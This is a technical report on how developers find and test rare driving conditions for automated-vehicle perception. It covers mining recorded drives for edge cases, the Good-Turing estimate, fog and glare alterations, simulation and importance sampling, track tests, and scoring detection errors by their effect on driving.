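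Differences within a single value can matter too. Zhu simulated an oncoming car that pulls out to overtake a stopped one. When the oncoming car drove at 9 metres per second, the automated vehicle stopped 16.3 metres away from it. At 11.1 metres per second the gap shrank to 5.6 metres, and when the oncoming car also started 20 metres farther back, the two collided. All three runs could count as the same case on a list. The simulation gave the vehicle perfect information about its surroundings, so the failure lay in prediction and planning. But the density of fog or the distance to a pedestrian could affect perception similarly.

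Pairwise coverage also leaves out the order of events, such as driving out of a dark tunnel into low sun, unless the list includes that order as a separate value. Zhu suggests reporting a coverage index, which is the number of tests carried out divided by the number of tests the list allows. The index helps track progress, but it can reach 100% even if the list omits a condition such as damp roads.

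### Finding unlisted cases in recorded driving

Test fleets record far more traffic than anyone can watch, and some of it contains conditions that nobody thought of in a workshop. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, distinguish detecting edge cases in existing data from generating them with simulation or synthetic data. Detected cases have the advantage that they really happened. Testers also want better methods. Liao and colleagues drew seven needs from their survey of testers, and one was more variety in corner cases.

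The simplest signal is a disengagement, when the safety driver takes over from the automation. Zhu used 146 disengagements from Volkswagen prototypes in Hamburg, with five seconds of data before and after each. In one, the vehicle was turning left while a cyclist rode over the crosswalk. The software had detected the cyclist, but the vehicle did not slow down, so the driver intervened. Only three of the 163 objects in the object list mattered at that point.

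Zhu wrote a program that turns such recordings into test scenarios. It first corrects the size and type of each object, using the moments when the sensors had the best view of it. It then discards objects that cannot affect the vehicle's driving, removes phantom objects and joins broken tracks. If one track ends and another begins shortly afterwards in nearly the same place, it treats them as one object. On ten recordings set aside for checking, the program cut 1,154 objects to 71 and kept all 50 that people had marked as relevant. It also removed all 22 phantoms among the objects it had selected.

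These are good results on a small sample, but the program has a serious limitation for testing perception. It works from the object list, so if the perception system missed a pedestrian, the reconstructed scenario leaves the pedestrian out. A later version of the software could then pass the test even if it drove through the place where the pedestrian had been standing. To investigate misses, developers have to keep the raw sensor data. They also need ways to detect misses without relying on a safety driver, who may overlook a miss that causes no trouble and who is absent from a driverless vehicle.

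Disagreement is one such signal. If the lidar returns a dense cluster of points where the camera software detects nothing, one of them is probably wrong. Developers can also run a larger network on the recordings afterwards, when it doesn't have to produce results within a fraction of a second, and compare the objects it detects with those the vehicle detected at the time. Neither comparison finds an object that both systems missed, which is a real risk if both networks were trained on the same images.

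An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data a recording is. Schmidt and colleagues take the part of a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers, run it on all the training images and store the results. For a new image, they measure the distance to its 50th-nearest stored neighbour, or estimate how densely the stored results lie around it. Engineers can then look at the strangest images first. (Detecting unfamiliar input while driving is a harder task, because the vehicle has to react at once.)

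They trained a network on the clear-weather street images of Cityscapes and measured how often the density score ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. For a separate collection of images with fog, rain, snow and darkness, the result was 99.9%, although a different camera or town may explain part of that. Adding artificial fog to Cityscapes images is a fairer test, since everything else stays the same. The result was then 68% for light fog, 87% for medium fog and 98.5% for thick fog. Thick fog also harmed recognition most, so the density score was best at detecting the images where recognition suffered most, at least over these three levels. A simpler score, the network's own uncertainty averaged over the image, did worse than guessing on most of the datasets.

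Vision-language models let engineers search stored images by description. Such a model learns from images with captions and represents both as lists of numbers that can be compared. An engineer can type "truck lying on its side across a motorway", and the program ranks millions of images by how closely they match. This is quick and needs no special detector for overturned trucks, but it finds only what someone thought to type. To find things no one thought to search for, a developer can have the model describe each image and then check the description for things missing from the vehicle's object list. A person still has to check the results, because the model may describe things that aren't there. Liao and colleagues found that research on using such models in testing was still mainly theoretical.

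### The heavy tail and the Good-Turing estimate

Mining makes the list longer, but Koopman thinks it will never be nearly finished. He expects rare driving situations to have a heavy tail, meaning that there are huge numbers of them, each very unlikely, with a combined risk too large to ignore. He compares collecting data to studying a million Powerball lottery tickets, a sample that would probably not include a single $1 million prize.

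How much repairs help depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how many rare kinds of failure there are and how often each occurs. Suppose two fleets each meet one surprise every 10,000 miles, where a surprise is an event that the system handled wrongly and nobody had listed beforehand. In the first fleet, ten kinds of surprise each occur once per 100,000 miles. Its engineers will probably have seen all ten within a million miles or so, and if their repairs work, the surprises stop. In the second fleet, 10,000 kinds each occur once per 100 million miles, so repairing one kind prevents only one in 10,000 surprises.

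The Good-Turing estimate can tell these fleets apart. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. To use it, engineers sort their logged surprises into kinds and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is approximately

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of surprises logged and n₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If 300 of 1,000 logged surprises are of a kind seen once, about 30% of the next surprises will be new.

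Of the 1,000 surprises in the log, 300 are the only one of their kind. If we remove one surprise at random, there is therefore a 300 in 1,000 chance that the remaining 999 include no other like it. Treating the removed surprise as the next one on the road gives an estimate of about 30% for the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet in the log.

After 1,000 surprises, the first invented fleet would have seen each of its ten kinds about 100 times. No kind would have occurred just once, so the estimate would be zero. In the second fleet, about 905 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 90%. A real developer can repeat the calculation as the log grows. If the estimate drops quickly, the tail is probably manageable. If it is still 25% after 10,000 surprises, Koopman's argument looks strong for that system.

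The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. "Animal on the road" might be one kind, or deer, dogs and escaped horses might be three. In the Hamburg workshops, only 15 of the 122 conditions came up in more than one scene, which suggests that many more remain to be found. But Zhu also grouped the conditions into eight clusters, such as road condition or occlusion, that recurred across the scenes, and if each cluster counts as one kind, the list looks nearly complete. A sensible rule is to put two surprises in the same kind only if one repair would fix both, though engineers may not know whether it would until they try it.

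The estimate also holds only if future surprises come from the same mixture of conditions as past ones. It doesn't cover winter if the log was recorded only in summer, or a city the fleet has never visited. A single snowstorm that produces 200 similar entries makes the log look more repetitive than it is. The log also leaves out misses that nobody noticed.

### Covering enough of the risk

A developer can reply to Koopman that a vehicle, like a human driver, does not need to have met every situation in advance. The important quantity is the total harm from unlisted situations, which depends on how often they occur and how well the vehicle copes with them. If surprises occur once every 1,000 miles and 30% are of a new kind, a new kind appears about every 3,300 miles. If only one new kind in 1,000 leads to a crash, because the vehicle usually slows down or stops in time, such crashes occur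 about once every 3.3 million miles.

Koopman agrees that safety depends on catching enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, rather than catching all of them. He doubts that the industry is close, and expects that reaching that point could easily take a decade, if it is possible at all.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the share of new situations that end in a crash, which a test list cannot provide. In the example above, that share was one in 1,000. If it were one in 100, there would be a crash every 330,000 miles. Koopman also warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a vehicle may not slow down when it should. Developers can get some evidence by withholding some newly mined cases from the engineers and using them only for testing. Generic obstacles, like the cubes in the rail yard, serve a similar purpose.

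A developer who wants to cover risk rather than cases should also make a separate estimate for serious surprises. If 40 of the 1,000 surprises could have badly injured someone, and 24 of those 40 were the only one of their kind, the estimate for serious surprises is 60%, twice the overall figure. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 40 events, but it does not justify less caution.

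These figures soon go out of date because traffic changes. Rahmani and colleagues mention electric scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared and are now common in many cities. A developer who had finished the list a year before scooters appeared would have had to revise it.

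## Producing rare conditions with altered images, simulation and test tracks

Waiting for a rare condition, such as a pale trailer in low sun, to appear on public roads would take too long and could hurt someone. Developers can instead alter existing recordings, build the scene in a simulator, or set it up with real vehicles on a closed track. Altering an image takes a fraction of a second of computing, while a track test needs a car, a crew and sometimes the right weather. A simulator takes more work than altering a recording and is not always more realistic, because its whole scene may be a model, whereas the altered recording still shows a real street. However, the simulated scene responds when the vehicle brakes. A track test exposes real sensors to physical objects in real light.

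### Adding fog and glare to recordings

Suppose a detector finds a truck 100 metres ahead in a clear-weather image. A developer then adds fog to the image and runs the detector again. If the detector now misses the truck, the added fog is responsible, because nothing else has changed.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives typical formulas for such changes. Its fog formula is

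I′ = (1 − α) × I + α × 255 × M,

where I is the original brightness of a pixel from 0 (black) to 255 (white), M is a cloudy pattern with values between 0 and 1, and α is the opacity of the fog, drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.8. At an opacity of 0.6, the scene keeps only 40% of its contrast. For glare, the software adds a round bright spot that fades towards its edge. It adds at least 255 at the centre, so the pixels there turn white whatever they showed before. Sensor noise is simpler still: a small random number added to each pixel imitates a camera working in the dark.

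These formulas leave out some physics. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and the fraction of contrast that remains is roughly e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. If visibility is 150 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, a cyclist 25 metres away keeps about 61% of their contrast and the truck at 100 metres keeps about 14%. The formula above gives both of them 40%, so it removes too much contrast from the cyclist and too little from the truck. A realistic version needs the distance to every pixel, which a simulator can supply. *FogDrive* (2026) pairs the clear views from about 660 simulated scenes with versions at three calibrated fog densities, for both camera and lidar data.

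Adding glare to an image has a similar weakness. A real camera facing the sun may shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the image. A bright spot added afterwards doesn't cause this darkening, so a pedestrian in the shadows at the edge of the image stays as visible as before.

When a vehicle combines sensors, the tester has to alter all their signals consistently. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog changes the images and also removes lidar points, at a rate that depends on distance. Snow adds false lidar points, and darkness affects only the cameras. If a tester fogged the images but left the lidar data unchanged, the detector would rely mostly on the lidar and look better than it is.

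Researchers have turned these alterations into benchmarks. One, nuScenes-C, applies 20 kinds of corruption to nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings. *MambaFusion* (2026) introduces a detector that scored 74.9 on the clean recordings and 68.5 on average over the corrupted ones. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The detector lost about 8.5% of its clean score to the corruptions. An older detector, RoboFusion, started from 69.9 and lost almost exactly the same share. The newer detector was more accurate on both the clean and corrupted recordings, but no less sensitive to the corruptions.

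These are its developers' own results, and an average over 20 corruptions can hide a large loss on one of them. MambaFusion kept at least 99% of its score when lidar points were missing, so its score must have fallen by more than the average under some other corruptions. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) measures losses by type of weather, using clean and altered versions of the same driving videos. Across 23 models, average accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points in snow, 8.9 in rain, 8.7 in fog and 6.4 at night (from 72.1% to 65.7%). However, these models answer questions about a video and can sometimes answer correctly without seeing an object that snow hides, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much worse a vehicle's detector would perform.

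*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested whether networks that accurately label the pixels of artificially altered images also do so for real street images taken in bad conditions. Overall, scores on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.759, so a network that did well on one set usually did well on the other. The correlation was higher for real snow, at 0.867, but only 0.349 for fog. Altered brightness barely predicted performance at night (0.270). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

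A developer choosing between two detectors for a foggy coast should therefore not rely on added fog. Altered recordings are more useful for a quick check after each software change, since a computer can process thousands overnight, and for deciding which conditions deserve a more expensive test. Short videos are better than single images for this. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 33 perception models and found that those using a longer history of images coped considerably better with corrupted data.

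### Changes that should not alter the answer

Most recordings have no labels, because labelling every truck and pedestrian by hand is expensive. Metamorphic testing doesn't need labels, because it compares two outputs of the same system. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and counts a failure if the effect is different. If the tester adds light fog to a scene with a truck, the system should still detect the truck at about the same distance. If the tester adds a pedestrian to the lane, the vehicle should slow down, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct speed for either scene.

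The tester still has to decide when the rule applies. In fog so thick that no sensor could detect the truck, missing it is not a recognition error (though the vehicle should have slowed down or stopped long before). The method also cannot reveal a mistake that the detector makes on both images. If it misses the truck in the clear image and the foggy one, it passes because its output has not changed.

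Early versions of the method pasted objects into images crudely. *AutoMT* (2025) uses an image generator to add or replace road users and accounts for lighting and shadows. Editing each frame of a video separately would make an added pedestrian flicker, so AutoMT gives one edited image to a second network, which generates the following frames. AutoMT acknowledges that the results may not match reality perfectly. If a detector misses a generated pedestrian, someone should check the image before reporting a fault, because the generator may have drawn the pedestrian incorrectly, for example with three legs.

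Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited hazards such as a collapsed road surface into real nuScenes scenes. They paired 850 scenes with 21 kinds of hazard, giving 17,850 combinations. A vision-language model judged 3,446 of these suitable, based on criteria such as whether the scene had enough space for the hazard, and 3,181 edited scenes passed a quality review. People then checked 168 of these and accepted 163.

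The researchers ran seven driving models on each original and edited scene. The models plan a path from the sensor data, so the test covers planning as well as perception. The best model planned a path through the hazard region in 78% of the edited scenes, and the worst did so in 92%. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most when the hazard appeared, so it was evidently reacting to something in the image, but its path still entered the region in 79% of cases.

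These rates are alarming, but they have no baseline. Luo and colleagues report unsafe rates only for the edited scenes, since the hazard does not exist in the originals. Measuring how often the original path crossed the same patch of road would have shown how many collisions the models avoided by reacting. The edits also change only the camera images. A lidar recording of the same street would still show intact road, so the method does not suit a vehicle that relies on both cameras and lidar unless the lidar data is edited too.

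### Building the scene in a simulator

A recording cannot respond to the vehicle. If the software brakes for a truck, the next recorded image still shows the truck getting closer at the original speed. A simulator calculates where the vehicle would be after braking and produces the sensor data for that position. Engineers call this closed-loop testing, and they need it to find out whether a late detection leads to a crash.

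In a conventional simulator, designers build the road and its users as three-dimensional models, and the software calculates what each sensor would register. For a camera, it traces light from the sun to the surfaces and into the lens. For lidar, it sends out virtual pulses and records where they hit. Radar is harder to simulate because the waves can bounce off several surfaces before they return. The tester has complete control over the scene and knows what and where every object is. But a detector trained on real images may miss a simulated trailer because its surface looks unrealistic, a problem that would not occur with a real trailer.

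In neural reconstruction, a network learns the shape and appearance of a street from recordings of a real drive and can then render it from slightly different positions. The tester can move the vehicle half a lane to the left or insert a truck. The street looks real because it comes from real images, but the quality falls as the vehicle moves away from the recorded path. The network also has no data on areas the cameras did not record, such as the space hidden behind a parked van.

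Developers train a generative world model on large amounts of driving video to predict the next images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. The model can then produce video of an overturned truck in a snowstorm on request, without a recording of the particular street. The second network in AutoMT similarly generates a video from one image and information such as the vehicle's speed. However, nobody has specified where the objects are, so a truck may change length between frames, and the tester has no reliable object list to compare with the detector's output. World models are good for producing variety, but conventional simulation is better when the exact distance matters.

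*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to measure how much unfamiliar scenes hurt driving models. The test has 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains a situation of the kind the model trained on. The other has the same road and traffic but one new thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the share of routes completed successfully fell by 22.8% on average. For TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, the share fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

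A rule-based driver with access to the true positions of all objects fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the new routes could still be driven. But PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also received the true positions, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. Perception errors could not have caused this drop, because PlanT 2.0 does no perception of its own. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. If the researchers had tested only complete camera-based systems, they might have blamed many of these failures on perception.

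One test put a wall across the road, in most cases with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All the models examined in detail went from near-perfect scores to zero. The picture might explain why cameras missed the wall, but TransFuser++ had lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it. Lidar is of little use if the network has learned to ignore the obstacles it detects. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their scores carry over to real roads, and the models come from research rather than from vehicles on sale.

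### Feeding errors straight to the planner

Simulating realistic images is slow, and a developer who wants to test only how the planner handles perception errors can skip the images. The simulator takes its list of the objects actually in the scene, adds errors and passes the altered list to the planner. It might delete a truck for half a second, move it two metres sideways or label it as a bridge.

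To choose realistic errors, the developer first runs the real detector on labelled recordings and notes when it fails. A statistical model, called a perception error model, then estimates the chance of a miss from properties of the object and the scene. The lecture slides *Autonomous Vehicles* (Ramamoorthy, 2026) give an example whose inputs include the type of object, its height and how much of it is hidden. During a simulation, the model determines at each moment whether the planner receives the object.

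The model has to reproduce how long misses last, because whatever hides a vehicle in one image is usually still there in the next. Suppose a detector processes ten images per second and misses a distant truck in 10% of them. A single patch of glare can hide the truck for two seconds, or 20 images in a row. If the model treated each miss as independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be 0.1 to the power of 20. Such long losses would almost never appear in simulation, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the tracker could keep track of the truck through every run of misses.

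An error model also leaves out the effects of conditions missing from its data. If the recordings contain no low sun, the simulation will not include the detection errors that low sun causes. The method works well for finding out how long a missed detection the vehicle can tolerate, but it cannot reveal new causes of missed detections.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Developers learn little from most simulated encounters because they end safely. Failure search looks for encounters that don't. The tester defines a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle minus two metres, and a program varies the scene to make that margin as small as possible. If lowering the sun reduces the margin from five metres to three, the program lowers the sun further. The program has found a failure when the margin becomes negative.

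Programs that change numbers at random in this way need many attempts. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model to generate the scenes instead. A second language model checks each scene for flaws, a simulator runs the improved version, and the first model uses the results either to vary a promising scene or to generate a very different one. The researchers report that this found more hazards than the baseline methods. Their framework is for autonomous systems in general, so the gain may differ for road vehicles.

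To estimate how often the vehicle would fail on the road, the developer has to know how common each tested scene is there. A count of 50 failures from a search is not enough, because the search was designed to find failures.

Suppose glare affects 0.1% of encounters with a truck, and the perception system misses the truck in 0.1% of those. Misses in glare then occur in 0.001 × 0.001 of all encounters, or one in a million. If the developer estimates this rate by simulating ordinary encounters at random, the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of misses. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 misses, or about 100 million simulated encounters.

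Now suppose the developer simulates only encounters with glare. Misses are a thousand times more common there, so 100,000 encounters are enough to produce 100 misses. The miss rate within glare is 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%. The developer multiplies this by the share of encounters that have glare, also 0.1%, and again gets one in a million, with a thousandth as many simulated encounters.

This is a simple form of importance sampling. In general, the tester draws scenes from a distribution q in which failures are common and gives each failure a weight of p/q, where p is the scene's frequency on the road. In the example, every simulated glare encounter has a weight of 0.001.

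The calculation assumes that failures outside glare are rare enough to neglect. If the system also misses one truck in a million without glare, the true rate is twice the estimate, and simulating more glare would never reveal the error. To show with 95% confidence that misses without glare add no more than a tenth to the total, the developer would need about 30 million encounters without glare and no misses. The method reduces testing mostly by assuming that these misses are negligible instead of checking. An error of a factor of two in the frequency of glare would also double or halve the estimate.

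A more cautious developer could run 200,000 simulations, half of them with glare and half drawn at random from all encounters. A miss in glare would have a weight of about 0.002, and one outside glare a weight of 2. One unexpected miss outside glare would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. An estimate that changes this much with one miss is too erratic to be a good one, but the developer could see from the change that the original assumption was probably wrong.

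Testers usually don't know in advance which scenes need the most attention. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used a method that identifies these scenes as testing proceeds. One common version runs a batch of simulations, picks those with the smallest safety margins, shifts the next batch towards similar errors, and repeats. They combined the method with a perception error model for an automatic braking system with a camera, and obtained accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of simulations. These probabilities are accurate only for the simulated world, because the sampling can't correct an error model that, for example, underestimates how often glare hides a truck.

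### How often researchers have checked simulation against the road

The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways it can mislead testers. If the simulator is too easy, the vehicle passes in simulation and fails on the road, which they call false confidence. If the simulator is unrealistic in some other way, the vehicle may fail only in simulation, and engineers waste time on a problem that does not exist.

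The review covered 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Of these, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between the two, though in many cases the real-world data were recordings. Only 55 studies compared their simulation with a reference that was real throughout, from the scene through the sensors to the control of the vehicle, and 50 of those included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Sixteen studies had no substantive evaluation.

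When researchers check a simulation against the real world, their choice of measurements matters as much as how often they check. Making a simulated image look more like a photograph doesn't necessarily make the detector behave more as it would on the road. An observer may not notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second in the simulated brakes, but the delay can turn a near miss into a collision. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and three used all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of these studies had traced a difference in the sensor data through to a different test result.

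Manufacturers may check their simulators more thoroughly than this and not publish the results. The review excluded industrial reports, and 80% of the studies it included released no code, data or other material that an outsider could use to repeat the work.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and in reality and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail. An invented example with 200 tests shows why one overall figure is not enough:

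| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 170 | 10 |
| Failed in simulation | 12 | 8 |

The simulator predicted only 8 of the vehicle's 18 failures on the track, even though the two methods agree in 178 of the 200 tests (89%). A developer could use this simulator to find some real failures, but should not treat a pass as evidence of safety.

### Real vehicles on a closed track

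Some methods combine simulation with real hardware. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the vehicle's computer to a simulated world to see whether it keeps up with the sensor data. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated traffic. The car's brakes and tyres determine its stopping distance, as they would on the road, and nobody is hurt if it hits a virtual pedestrian. However, the cameras don't capture that pedestrian, so the method can show what happens when the car reacts late but not whether its sensors would detect someone in the dark.

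Testers need a physical target under real light for that. NHTSA ran such tests with an artificial crossing vehicle after the Williston crash.

In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published track tests of automatic braking for pedestrians at night. The 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester each approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h). IIHS varied the lighting and the dummy's clothes, which included black clothing and reflective strips like those on road workers' jackets. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided a collision in all but one. Reflective clothing makes a person much easier for human drivers to notice, but it did not reliably stop the Honda and the Mazda from hitting the dummy, and in some conditions they responded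 less to it than to black clothing.

A developer might not think to test reflective strips, because they seem like an aid to detection. Their effect is also hard to reproduce by altering images, since the strips reflect the headlights back to the car and their brightness changes as the car approaches. But IIHS tested complete production cars and could only observe whether they braked, so the results do not show whether the software failed to detect the dummy or detected it and then discarded the detection. The three cars also differ in too many ways to attribute the Subaru's success to one component.

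*PaniCar* (2025), by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, tested seven commercial driver assistance systems and four widely used object detectors with 14 patterns of flashing emergency lights. The study was prompted by a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. As the lights flashed, the detectors' confidence that a car was present rose and fell, sometimes dropping below the threshold for reporting one. A detector could therefore find the car in one image and miss it in another taken a fraction of a second later. A test based on single photographs might give either result, so testers have to film several cycles of the lights. The researchers also developed a correction that raised the lowest confidence by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 for two of the detectors. The experiments show that the effect is real but do not prove that it caused the Tesla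 crashes.

Weather is harder to arrange than lights. Some laboratories have chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around a real sensor, though Lambertenghi and colleagues found only three studies that used one. Chambers are usually too short to place a truck 100 metres from the sensor. Low sun needs no equipment, but it lasts only a short time on clear days, and its angle changes while the crew resets the target.

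A track team may manage a few dozen runs in a day, which is enough to expose a failure as common as those of the Honda and the Mazda, but not one that occurs once in a thousand encounters. Developers should therefore give priority to scenes that the vehicle barely passed in simulation, where a small modelling error could reverse the result, and to effects that simulators reproduce poorly, such as glare and reflections. They should also test a random sample of the scenes that the vehicle passed easily, because repeating only the suspicious cases would not show how often an easy pass was wrong.

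## Scoring perception errors by their effect on driving

A night of testing on altered recordings and simulated drives can produce thousands of misses and false alarms, and the developer has to decide which of them matter. The usual scores, which come from general image recognition, count errors regardless of how they would have affected the vehicle's driving.

### Precision, recall and average precision

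Suppose people have labelled 1,000 vehicles in a set of recordings. A detector reports 960 vehicles, and 950 of them match a label. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 950 / 960, or about 99%. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it reports, is 950 / 1,000, or 95%. The 50 unreported vehicles are misses, and the 10 unmatched reports are false alarms.

Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision. To summarise all thresholds at once, testers plot precision P against recall R and take the area under the curve:

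AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR.

This is the average precision for one class of object, such as trucks. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes.

None of these scores depends on where a missed object was. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. Rare views also have little effect on these scores. If five of 1,000 labelled trucks stand across the lane, missing all five lowers recall by half a percentage point.

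*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated junction where the detector misses one car, which is approaching from the left and will hit the automated vehicle. As the two vehicles get closer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

### Weighting errors by distance, time and braking

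The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that an object at 10 metres counts five times as much as one at 50 metres. However, this weighting does not account for motion. A car 10 metres ahead in a slow queue may be less urgent than a stopped truck 60 metres ahead on a motorway.

Time to collision takes the closing speed into account. Gamerdinger and colleagues convert it into a weight between 0 and 1,

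C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5))),

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The weight is about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. They also consider near misses and vehicles behind, multiply the result by the likely severity of the injury, and count the worst error 16 times as heavily as an ordinary one. These weights are a judgement. The junction example shows that the score reacts to a dangerous miss, as its designers intended, but does not show that it predicts crashes.

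Time to collision is calculated assuming constant speeds, so it can be long when the car ahead has just begun to brake. It also does not show whether there is still time to stop. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an alternative, the time to brake, which is the time left before braking must begin. For the stopped truck at the start of this report, the time to collision was four seconds and the time to brake was a little under two.

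Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance d, a vehicle travelling at speed v with a reaction delay t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t)).

A miss's score is the highest value reached while the object goes undetected. In recordings from two public collections, 65% to 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error.

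The remaining errors still need checking because the calculation first selects every object that could conceivably reach the vehicle's path, without using a map of the lanes. In one of the collections, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were off the vehicle's path, often more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors to examine, not to certify safety.

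An error in distance or speed can be as dangerous as a miss. If the software places a truck at 100 metres when it is 60 metres away, the vehicle brakes too late. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups such errors with misses, because both make an unsafe situation look safe.

### Comparing the planned paths

Another approach is to use a planner to determine which errors matter. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes running a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and scoring how far the two predictions of the vehicle's future positions differ. Missing a parked car behind a fence does not affect the score, but missing a truck across the lane does, because the planner continues toward the truck instead of stopping.

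The score depends on the planner, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) notes. A poor planner can hide an error. If it would have driven into the truck even with a perfect object list, missing the truck doesn't change its path or affect the score. The score also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, because a cautious detour and a failure to brake can differ from the original path by the same amount.

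### Which scores predict collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues compared such scores with driving outcomes in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight lidar detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and connected the resulting 16 versions to the same planner in the CARLA simulator. Each version drove 36 routes in dense traffic. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the outcomes, ignoring the sign. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

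| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (mAP plus errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, although its correlation with the driving score fell. The planner-based scores did worse than plain average precision, which counts against the argument that the best way to judge perception errors is with a planner. But the study tested only simple differences between paths, with a single planner.

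The high correlations are also less reassuring than they look. Half of the detectors were only half trained, which probably widened the range of quality and made them easier to rank. A developer usually has to choose between two good detectors, which are harder to rank. The routes contained ordinary dense traffic, so the study provides little evidence about a detector that fails only with side-on trailers in fog.

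Scores for planned paths also vary in how well they predict driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the distance between the planned path and the recorded human one did not reliably predict how well a system drove in simulation. A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, although the system it ranked third came fifth in simulated driving.

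Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores in about four minutes per detector, while the simulated driving took three days. A developer can reasonably use the scores to discard weak versions first, then run the simulator only on the rest.

### Why misses come in runs

All these scores can still mislead if they treat each image separately. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same error. Successive images of a truck are nearly the same, so misses tend to come in runs. A perception error model therefore has to reproduce how long these runs last.

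Suppose two detectors process ten images per second and both miss 5% of trucks per image. One misses at random. The other always detects 95% of trucks and never detects the rest. The chance that a truck goes undetected for a full second is

- independent misses: 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion
- one persistent miss: 0.05 = 1 in 20.

Their recall is identical, but one of them would hit a stopped truck in every twentieth encounter unless something else intervened.

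*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a more realistic case in which a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and another five misses interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash, so a crash needs at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 images. The lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of the test images from uncrowded scenes, and the researchers used 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000.

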